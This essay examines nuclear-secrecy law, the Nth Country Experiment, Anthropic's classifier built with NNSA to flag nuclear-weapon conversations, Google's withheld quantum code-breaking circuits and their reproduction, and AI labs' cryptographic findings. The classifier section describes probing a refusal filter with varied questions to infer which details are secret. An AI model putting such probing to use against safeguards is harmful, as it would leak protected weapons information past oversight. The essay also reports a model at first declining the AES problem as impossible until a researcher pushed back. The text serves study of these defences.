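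In 2026, the Department of Energy nearly gave its nuclear classification rule an expiry date. An April 2025 executive order had directed the department to add such dates to many of its rules, so that each would lapse unless officials renewed it. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued on May 29, would have given most of the affected rules one year and the nuclear classification rule five. The department withdrew it on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). A companion proposal with the same provisions remains, so the classification rule could still get an expiry date.

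If the regulation did lapse, Restricted Data would still exist, because the Act defines it. The lapse would put at risk the provisions that make the category manageable, such as the criterion about widely known facts, the presumption that basic science is open, and the requirement for a senior official's signature.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the US nuclear weapons design laboratories, began a secret experiment to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Four countries had already tested nuclear weapons, and analysts in Washington worried about an unknown "Nth country" that might be next. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the experiment's aim from the declassified report.

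The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected the government's released records on the project. Livermore began the project with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. The physicists could use the open literature and get unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to conscientiously avoid classified information.

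The laboratory also tried to keep hints from reaching the physicists. A committee of staff followed the work, but they could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, explained that this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions," which could show the physicists that an idea was wrong.

Livermore had expected the work to take a year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort, and the project ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then toured government agencies to present their work, and learned whether the design was any good only after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

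The experiment is strong evidence that a small group could rederive the outline of one of the government's best-protected secrets, but weaker evidence that an ordinary group could. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked at a weapons laboratory, with its computers and its library of unclassified reports. An appendix to their report discusses "possible security leak[s]" that they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors have removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much these helped. Nobody built the device, so the result rests on experts' judgment of a paper design, which is a weaker test than detonating it.

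The physicists considered their design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Hans Bethe had similarly thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect." Morland's article may have revealed the idea behind that secret, but producing a design that anyone would trust takes more than the idea.

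Quist writes that classification is usually not worthwhile if a secret would take less than one person-year to work out. The estimate of three person-years is above that limit, so by Quist's standard the secret still had some value in 1967. But the estimate applies to one group at one date, and a tool that did two-thirds of the reading and calculating would have cut the effort to one person-year.

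The government protected the results as though they had come from its own weapons program. The physicists had security clearances, because anything they designed would be secret as soon as they thought of it. Frank told audiences that only two facts about the project were unclassified: that it had used open sources and that it had succeeded. When the Energy Department released the reports decades later, reviewers removed the conclusions, most of the technical content, and the bibliography, even though it listed only public sources.

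Even a list of public books can be sensitive, because it would show a reader which few of many thousands of publications mattered. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. Compiling the list is the part of the physicists' work that a model with access to a good library might repeat most easily, because searching and sorting documents requires no laboratory.

### Materials and hands-on skill

Three young physicists were able to design a bomb from library books in 1967. Nuclear secrecy still lasted, partly because it was never the only safeguard. One purpose of the Atomic Energy Act is government control over special nuclear material, whoever owns it. The material is hard to make and leaves physical traces that inspectors can look for.

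By the experiment's estimates, three people could produce the design, but the plants to make the material would have cost about $60 million at 1960s prices. Running them would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The National Security Archive still regards access to this material as the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The other barrier is skill that people don't learn from documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, examined the history of nuclear weapons programs and designers' recollections. They use "tacit knowledge" for skills "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams." A baker can write down a bread recipe, but a beginner usually has to bake several bad loaves, or spend an hour beside the baker, to learn when the dough has been kneaded enough.

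According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's summary for The Independent, physicists in the 1940s badly underestimated how hard it would be to build the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists hadn't expected to be difficult. After the Nth Country Experiment, Frank made the related point that people had believed since the war that a few sheets of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country, but most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

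MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented." If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the documents would survive but some of the skill would be lost, and a later program would have to partly reinvent the weapons. This matters for secrecy rules because an AI model that rederives a correct design has produced only the knowledge that can be written down, and using the design also takes skill.

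Information can't replace a factory, but it still saves time, because it can stop a program from spending a year on a mistake. The wartime scientists weren't sure that a bomb was possible, whereas Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden started out knowing that it was and had two decades of published research to draw on.

How much time it saves depends on what else the builder is waiting for. Suppose a government works on the design and the material at the same time, taking D years for the one and M years for the other. Leaving out assembly, it is ready after

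max(D, M)

years, whichever is longer. If the design takes three years and the material eight, a perfect design on the first day saves nothing, because the government still waits eight years for the material. But if a group steals the material or buys it ready-made, M is close to zero, and the same design saves all three years. Design secrecy therefore matters most against people who have already got past the material controls. When journalists asked Selden about terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he thought a group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

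*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country would need to build a bomb besides the will to have one. The list includes uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. An AI model can help with some of the specialist knowledge but very little of the rest.

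The skill barrier is less certain than the material one. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied weapons programs that had no AI system to help when something went wrong, so their history can't show how much skill such a system could replace. The closest direct evidence comes from laboratory trials that gave biology novices access to AI models.

### Can a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, apply the Atomic Energy Act to language models. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer may have communicated Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the answer entirely from public sources. They think there is "a high chance" that the developer would be liable. They rely on the *Progressive* case, where the danger also came from a new combination of public facts. Under the Act, the government could demand information from a developer it suspected,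 or ask a court to stop anyone "about to" break the law.

The argument is plausible but has little legal authority behind it. One trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in 1979, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Morland also knew what his article contained, whereas a developer usually doesn't know what its model will output for a particular user. That makes it harder to show that the developer intended harm or had reason to expect it.

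Zhang and Henderson reply that developers have supplied some of that evidence themselves. Several have warned publicly that advanced models might help people make nuclear and other weapons. If courts followed Warren's approach, such a warning could show that the company had reason to believe its model was dangerous. This would give developers a reason not to test their models or publish the results, because a developer that did both would be easier to prosecute than one that did no testing.

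How a developer releases a model affects what might count as secret. With a hosted model, the developer can put filters between the model and its users, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the dangerous outputs might then be Restricted Data. With open weights, users can remove or bypass any filter. If people can retrieve nuclear information from the weights, the model itself, or at least the weights responsible, might be secret from the moment training put the information there.

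The regulation's wording gives this some support. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of weights is in electronic form, and running it could reveal a secret. Anyone who plans to release matter that might contain Restricted Data must first have the government review it. Read literally, the rule would require an open-weight developer to submit a sufficiently capable model for review before publishing it, though the officials who wrote the rule in 2018 were presumably thinking of reports and drawings.

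These rules apply fairly well to a secret blueprint hidden in a file, but much less clearly to a model that contains no blueprint and could work one out. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Princeton CITP, the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. The classification covered the paper but not Phillips's ability to write it again, which he presumably still had. A model that has learned physics is more like Phillips than like his paper, so calling its weights Restricted Data would mean classifying the ability to work out a design.

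The case for controlling a model's weights is stronger than the case for controlling an undergraduate, because weights can be copied and sent over the internet. But if the model's ability to work out restricted information comes from general skill in physics and mathematics, there may be no particular weights to remove. The government would then have to restrict the whole model, including its uses for engineers and physics teachers, because of answers it might never give.

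Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions. They also want it to evaluate open models that may contain nuclear information and systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with tools. Large companies can settle such matters privately with officials, but smaller developers need a published procedure. Zhang and Henderson also warn that federal law may leave little room for the states. The Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state powers over nuclear information, so a court might strike down state rules like those in SB-1047, a failed 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped to create.

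They end by questioning the doctrine itself. If ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on later steps than on the information. For nuclear weapons, the obvious later step is obtaining the material.

### Filtering for secrets the developer may not know

One attempt to keep a hosted model from helping with nuclear weapons relies on cooperation instead of prosecution. Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The classifier is a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations, medicine or policy.

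In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a top secret computing environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found. So the public can't tell from these tests whether Claude could produce Restricted Data.

After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. The agency had prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, but sharing customers' conversations to test it would have compromised their privacy, and the agency couldn't hand over classified material. So Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds more like them, some harmful and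 some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. The agency checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, 96.2% of the classifier's labels were right. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier labeled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

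These figures also reveal something about the test. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, and h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

1 − 0.052 × h = 0.962

which gives an h of about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so a test of 300 would have included only about 80 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a 45% chance of getting through 80 without a mistake.

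An error rate of 1% matters a lot in real use because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 10,000 people discuss nuclear subjects with Claude and ten of them want to build a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those, along with about 100 innocent people. After Anthropic began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier mistakenly flagged some conversations about current events during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A further step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

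The project was awkward because a developer can't easily filter for a fact without knowing something about it. The agency could have given Anthropic a very general warning about weapon design. That would reveal little, but a classifier built on it would probably block engineering students as well. A precise list would block fewer students but tell the company's staff more about what the government is hiding.

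If an AI system visibly refuses flagged questions, a user could send many slightly different questions and note which ones it refuses. The pattern might show which details the government considers important. The Energy Department's rule against confirming published statements exists to avoid such signals, because a comment can do more damage than the publication did. A filter built with detailed knowledge of what is secret risks giving users some of that confirmation automatically.

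Refusing to comment on accuracy protects secrets better when models state wrong answers confidently. A user who gets an answer about weapon design has no easy way to check it, and the people who could check it are not allowed to say whether it is right. This protection will weaken as models become more reliable or able to verify their own calculations.

Anthropic plans to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers can build similar classifiers with the agency. Each company that receives the indicators adds to the number of people who have to keep them secret. The indicators would be less useful to companies that release open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. Those companies could instead use the indicators to remove documents from the training data, but the model might still infer some of what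 those documents contained.

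## Google's unpublished quantum circuits and their reproduction

On March 31, 2026, Google's quantum computing group announced that breaking the cryptography behind Bitcoin would take a much smaller quantum computer than experts had assumed. The group published the computing resources the attack would need and a cryptographic proof that it had a working design, but not the design itself. Two months later, a researcher in France published a design that matched Google's.

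No law required this secrecy. Like a holder-based rule, Google's decision restricted only its own team and anyone who had learned the design in confidence. The design was also an objective secret in Quist's sense, and finding it took only mathematics and computing.

### What Google claimed

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key, which is a point on a curve. The public key is the result of adding a fixed starting point to itself as many times as the private key specifies. Software can compute the public key quickly, but working back to the private key takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than anyone can perform. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that would make finding the private key feasible, but nobody has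 built a quantum computer large enough to run it on real keys.

A quantum circuit is the list of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. The resources it needs depend largely on two numbers. The number of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, determines how large the computer must be, and the number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive elementary operations, mostly determines how long it must run.

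In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two circuits, one needing at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. Each logical qubit is made from hundreds of physical ones so that the computer can correct errors, and the team estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. A computer that had done half the work in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one before it goes through.

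Earlier designs had used fewer qubits by adding gates, or fewer gates by adding qubits. Litinski's 2023 design needed about 200 million Toffoli gates but more than twice as many qubits as the design by Chevignard and colleagues, which used the fewest. Their design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates. Google's estimate of physical qubits was nearly twenty times lower than Litinski's.

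Google's researchers had published their earlier code-breaking circuits in full. This time they withheld the circuits, arguing that attackers might use the details, and compared their decision to the embargo that security researchers observe while a company fixes a flaw. A software embargo usually lasts a few months, but they thought a longer one was justified because replacing the cryptography is difficult. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google's announcement, said that the company had consulted the US government and urged other research teams to follow its example.

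Saying nothing also had risks, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off preparing for it. But cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so an alarming estimate published without evidence could damage them even if it was wrong. The team therefore needed a way to support its numbers without showing the circuits.

### Proving that a circuit exists

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a blog post from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a small example. Someone privately enters 2 and 3 into a program that adds two numbers, and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

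In Google's case, the private input was the circuit and the program was a simulator that tested it. The program first computed a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that committed Google to that exact file. It then generated 9,024 test inputs, ran the circuit on each, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. The published proof shows that a circuit with that fingerprint passed every test within the stated limits.

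The tests covered one step of Shor's algorithm, adding two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the cost. Google used a restricted type of circuit for this step that an ordinary computer can simulate. The proof for the circuit with fewer qubits set limits of 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack performs the step 28 times, and each time it also looks up values in tables, which costs another 3 × 2¹⁶ gates. The total is

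28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

which is within the announced 90 million.

The program derived the test inputs from the circuit file itself, so Google couldn't choose easy ones, and any change to the circuit would have produced a different set. If a circuit gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing would be

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

which is practically zero. The test is weaker against rarer errors. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, and its designer could keep making meaningless changes to the file until it did. This hardly matters for the attack, since Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong.

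The proof method itself relies on elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues noted the irony that a large enough quantum computer could forge their proof.

### A forged proof

In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked a cryptography mailing list whether anyone had independently reviewed the result. Marin Ivezic, a consultant, replied that for this kind of claim the proof was an "arguably stronger form of verification than traditional peer review."

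About two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a false proof that passed Google's own checks. The proof was supposedly for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan, who found the method, exploited two mistakes in Google's simulator. To save time, the simulator didn't check that each instruction in the circuit file had a valid code. An invalid code could make it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The simulator also let an instruction use the same qubit as input and output, so a circuit could erase information, which real quantum gates can't do.

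A count of zero would have made any expert suspicious, but Ryan could have chosen a more believable number. Until Google fixed the simulator, a valid proof was not enough to show that a circuit existed. The flaw did not affect Google's scientific claim, because it showed only that somebody could cheat. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and the writers of proof software instead of scientific experts. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator with good documentation, and he could not have examined the secret circuits this way.

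### Who reproduced the circuits

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, released his circuits on June 1. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates. They gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs, and Schrottenloher published the code.

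| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Public competition, July 26 (easier task) | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| The same circuit, adapted to the full task | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

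He took the main idea from an earlier paper by members of Google's team. Adding points requires multiplying and dividing modulo a large prime, and circuits do this with a version of Euclid's algorithm. For the prime 13 and the number 5, the algorithm starts with the pair (13, 5). At each step, it halves the second number if that number is even. Otherwise, it puts the smaller number first, subtracts it from the larger one and halves the result. This produces the pairs (5, 4), (5, 2), (5, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 0).

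A quantum computer can't simply throw away intermediate results, so earlier circuits carried two more numbers through every step. The newer method records only which choice the algorithm made at each step. Working backwards through that record with a different number multiplies that number by 5 modulo 13, and running the whole circuit in reverse divides it by 5. The record is short because each step has only three possible outcomes, so three steps have 27 combinations, which fit into five bits.

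Schrottenloher, the paper's only author, thanks four people for discussions and doesn't mention using AI. He may still have used it, but no first-hand account credits AI with this reproduction.

Around the same time, Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, announced that two students on his team had used AI agents to replicate about 80% of Google's result over a weekend, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Coinlive doesn't explain what the 80% measures. Kannan's company later ran a competition, and the detailed record of it shows a more modest contribution from agents.

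Google had released its simulator so that others could check its proof. According to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026), Eigen Labs used this software to launch a public competition, ECDSA.Fail, on May 30. Participants and their AI agents submitted circuits, the software scored each one by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates, and everyone could build on the best ones. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people took part. By July 26, they had reduced the score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, half the score of Google's better circuit.

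The competition's task was easier than Google's because one of the two points was known in advance. When the organizers adapted the winning circuit to the full task, it still needed fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits. The adapted circuit gave wrong answers on about 0.19% of random inputs. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored Google's paper and helped organize the competition, so the two projects weren't entirely separate.

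Long and colleagues looked for evidence that an agent had made the key connection on its own and found none. Submissions using the record-and-replay method appeared only after Schrottenloher published it. This is weak evidence about what the agents could have done, because they had only a few days before his paper came out, few people had joined, and nobody had built good tools for searching the literature. Once the method was public, agents quickly implemented and refined it.

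Most of the later changes were small. Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes and found that 244 mainly removed unnecessary work, for example by comparing fewer digits, while only two replaced one algorithm with another. But several rarer changes that altered the circuit's structure coincided with disproportionately large improvements in the score. Agents did much of the programming and testing, while people chose directions, noticed when a search had stalled and supplied ideas about the overall design.

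Agents also helped with at least one larger idea. After July 26, a participant working with agents combined the record-and-replay method with another published technique that avoids comparing large numbers. This cut the Toffoli gates by about 26%, to 952,707, but added 171 qubits. Schrottenloher had taken the same kind of step in the spring by connecting published work from different places. Nobody ran a comparison group without AI, so it is unknown how much faster the agents made the work.

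### Secrets that spread to related work

*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) gives an account from inside Google's team. Craig Gidney had found the improvement about a year earlier and intended to publish it, as he had with similar results. Others questioned whether that was wise. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and the team didn't expect the secret to last the year.

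Gidney compares secrets to lies: "To keep one secret, you have to keep another." Circuits for breaking codes contain the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as circuits for other purposes, so a technique that improves one will improve the others. A few months before the announcement, the team's paper on Decoded Quantum Interferometry, an algorithm for optimization problems, had included a better way to multiply. Multiplication also uses more resources than any other part of adding points on a curve. Gidney writes that anyone could have worked out the secret by reading the team's earlier papers, and that Schrottenloher did so.

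To protect the circuits, Google would also have had to hold back the optimization paper, and perhaps later work that used the same multiplier. Each of those results has legitimate uses, and its authors are waiting to publish. More people would also have had to keep the secret, which makes leaks more likely.

This is another example of the mosaic effect, but the pieces were whole techniques. A reviewer checking the optimization paper for code-breaking secrets might have found nothing to remove, since the paper was about a different problem. Someone would have needed to recognize that both problems involve the same multiplication. Gidney's team did, but the optimization paper was already public by the time of the announcement.

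### What the announcement gave away

Before March, a researcher hoping to improve these circuits couldn't be sure that a large improvement was possible. The chance of success is

P(success) = P(solution exists) × P(finding it, if it exists)

Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 20% chance that a much better circuit exists, and a 50% chance of finding it within a few months if it does. The chance of success is 10%, so most people would work on something else. A proof that the circuit exists raises the chance to 50% without revealing how the circuit works. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also knew that a solution existed.

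Gidney cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney also expected the secrecy to attract attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He described the public competition as a direct result of Google's paper. The section on software flaws gives a formula for how long a secret survives.

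Researchers could also use the published numbers to rule out designs. Trail of Bits noted in April that one common way of dividing on a quantum computer needs an additional qubit for each of about 512 steps. A circuit as small as Google's must have avoided adding those qubits. Researchers could also learn from the difference between Google's two circuits, which was 250 qubits, close to the 256 needed to store one number. Schrottenloher explains that the circuits in both his pair and Google's differ by roughly one number's worth of working space.

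Babbush and colleagues knew that their proof would disclose some features of the design, but they judged that these would surprise nobody because other recent circuits shared them. A familiar feature can still be a useful clue if it eliminates an alternative. Schrottenloher notes that it was clear from Google's paper that the team had used the standard form of Shor's algorithm and not a compressed one. He had recently worked on a compressed version as one of Chevignard's co-authors, so he could tell from the paper that Google's savings had come from somewhere else.

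Google could have given away less by saying only that the attack now required substantially fewer resources, but that would have been hard to prove and of little use to anyone deciding how quickly to replace their cryptography. Defenders needed the qubit and gate counts, which rivals could also use as a guide.

Gidney had another worry about announcing a secret, which is that it shows criminals or governments whom to threaten for the details.

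### Did withholding fail?

Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly." The circuits stayed secret for about two months after the announcement, while Google's own deadline for replacing vulnerable cryptography is 2029. Before the announcement, most of a year had passed without anyone else publishing an equivalent design. This fits Gidney's view that publicity ended the secrecy sooner, though the paper with the key idea was available for only part of that earlier period.

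The other reading is that Google gained some time and warned the public. The time was of very little use, because nobody had a computer that could run the circuits. If such a machine is years away, getting the circuit two months later delays nothing, just as a short wait for a bomb design doesn't delay a builder who still lacks the material. Secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until suitable machines existed. Gidney put the chance that they could appear within years at between 10% and 50%.

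Even then, the secrecy would have protected people mainly against attackers who had a quantum computer but no specialists. Two days after the announcement, Jeffrey Burdges wrote on the mailing list that a well-funded attacker could always hire people to reproduce the result. If Schrottenloher started after the announcement, the derivation took at most two months of one expert's time, well under the person-year that Quist uses as a limit. Anyone who can build a machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits can pay an expert for that long. Attackers without specialists would matter more if companies eventually rented out such machines to the public.

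The warning was more valuable because it gave governments and companies a lower estimate of the resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), months before anyone else published one. But Google could have supported the same warning with stronger evidence by publishing the circuits. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, no longer praised the approach and argued that security teams could rely on the numbers now that the circuits were open. He has a commercial interest in the subject because his firm advises companies on replacing their cryptography, but the forged proof supports his point.

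Whether the proof was a success therefore depends on what Google would have done otherwise. Publishing everything would have given defenders stronger evidence, and the two months gained by holding the circuits back protected nobody. But the proof was clearly better than saying nothing, which would have left defenders planning with outdated estimates of the resources an attack needs. Gidney's account suggests that Google might have said nothing, since some people had objected to publication.

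Others have continued to withhold circuits. In August, Quantum Zeitgeist reported that the company WarpSpeed had used AI to design a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, and had certified it with a zero-knowledge proof. The circuit scores about 1.197 billion on the ECDSA.Fail measure. The best open circuit that Long and colleagues reported in September scored 1.259 billion, so publishing WarpSpeed's design would have given an attacker only about a 5% improvement over it.

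## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI laboratories in 2026

On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies would not publish the methods. Months earlier, Anthropic had published attacks on other cryptography in full. The US government helped decide what the public would learn about the new weaknesses, whereas Google had made its own decision to withhold its quantum circuits. The government also reportedly asked the companies to stop looking for more weaknesses.

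### The attacks Anthropic published in July

On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attacks on two algorithms. The model had already found mistakes in cryptographic software, where programmers had implemented sound algorithms badly. The new flaws were in the mathematics of the algorithms themselves, so careful programming can't avoid them.

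One of the algorithms, HAWK, is a digital signature scheme, which lets a browser check that a website is authentic. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK for protection against future quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its former security, which removes much of its appeal.

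The other algorithm, AES, is the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one key. The version the model attacked scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker variants with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The model made the best attack on a seven-round variant 200 to 800 times faster. The faster attack is still far from practical, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

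Both attacks took few resources to derive. The person supervising the HAWK work was trained in theoretical computer science but had no expertise in that branch of cryptography. The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the team could run it and see whether it recovered a key. An attacker can check any practical attack the same way, so slow verification mostly delays attacks that nobody could carry out anyway.

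The AES project nearly ended early. The model's first responses were that improvement was impossible because so many experts had studied the cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try, and the model then began producing new ideas. Announcing that a weakness exists could similarly encourage a rival to search for it, as Google's announcement did for quantum circuits.

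Anthropic showed the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to government and industry partners. It then published both papers, working code for the HAWK attack and the model's reasoning during the AES discovery. It also worked with academics at three universities to release a public benchmark of how well models attack ciphers. Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

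### From the lattice papers to the joint statement

Anthropic's next findings concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that are hard to solve. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but should also withstand attacks by quantum computers.

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic shared the findings privately with several cryptographers in November. Rumors spread, and on November 26 *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Respected cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such findings calmly, but its new website made people more anxious.

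Anthropic published the work on November 30, and it was much less alarming than the rumors. According to *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026), the review group found that the new attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices and doesn't improve on the known attacks by ordinary computers.

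Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's systems, urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but named neither the companies nor the systems. The agency and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

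On December 5, the companies identified themselves as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics that "have always existed." The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish the methods or the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

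Officials did not name the affected algorithms, but their statements said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and advised switching to them. Those standards replace public-key algorithms, which let two computers with no shared key set up a secure connection. The common public-key algorithms rely on either elliptic curves or the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a careful reader could have narrowed the candidates to these two kinds from the official statements alone. On December 7, the New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by an academic cryptographer (Grubbs, 2026).

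### Why two separate discoveries matter

When two laboratories find weaknesses separately, it becomes more likely that any laboratory with similar models could do it, because a single laboratory might have succeeded through luck or an unusual idea.

Suppose a weakness is either hard to find, so that a leading laboratory has a 5% chance of finding it in a year, or easy, so that the chance is 50%. Before anyone finds it, an expert thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is easy. After one laboratory succeeds, the probability that it is easy rises to

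(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

If a second laboratory succeeds independently, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.05²) ≈ 92%

These percentages are invented to illustrate how much a second discovery can add. It would add much less if twenty laboratories had tried and eighteen had failed, but that is unlikely because few companies have models this capable.

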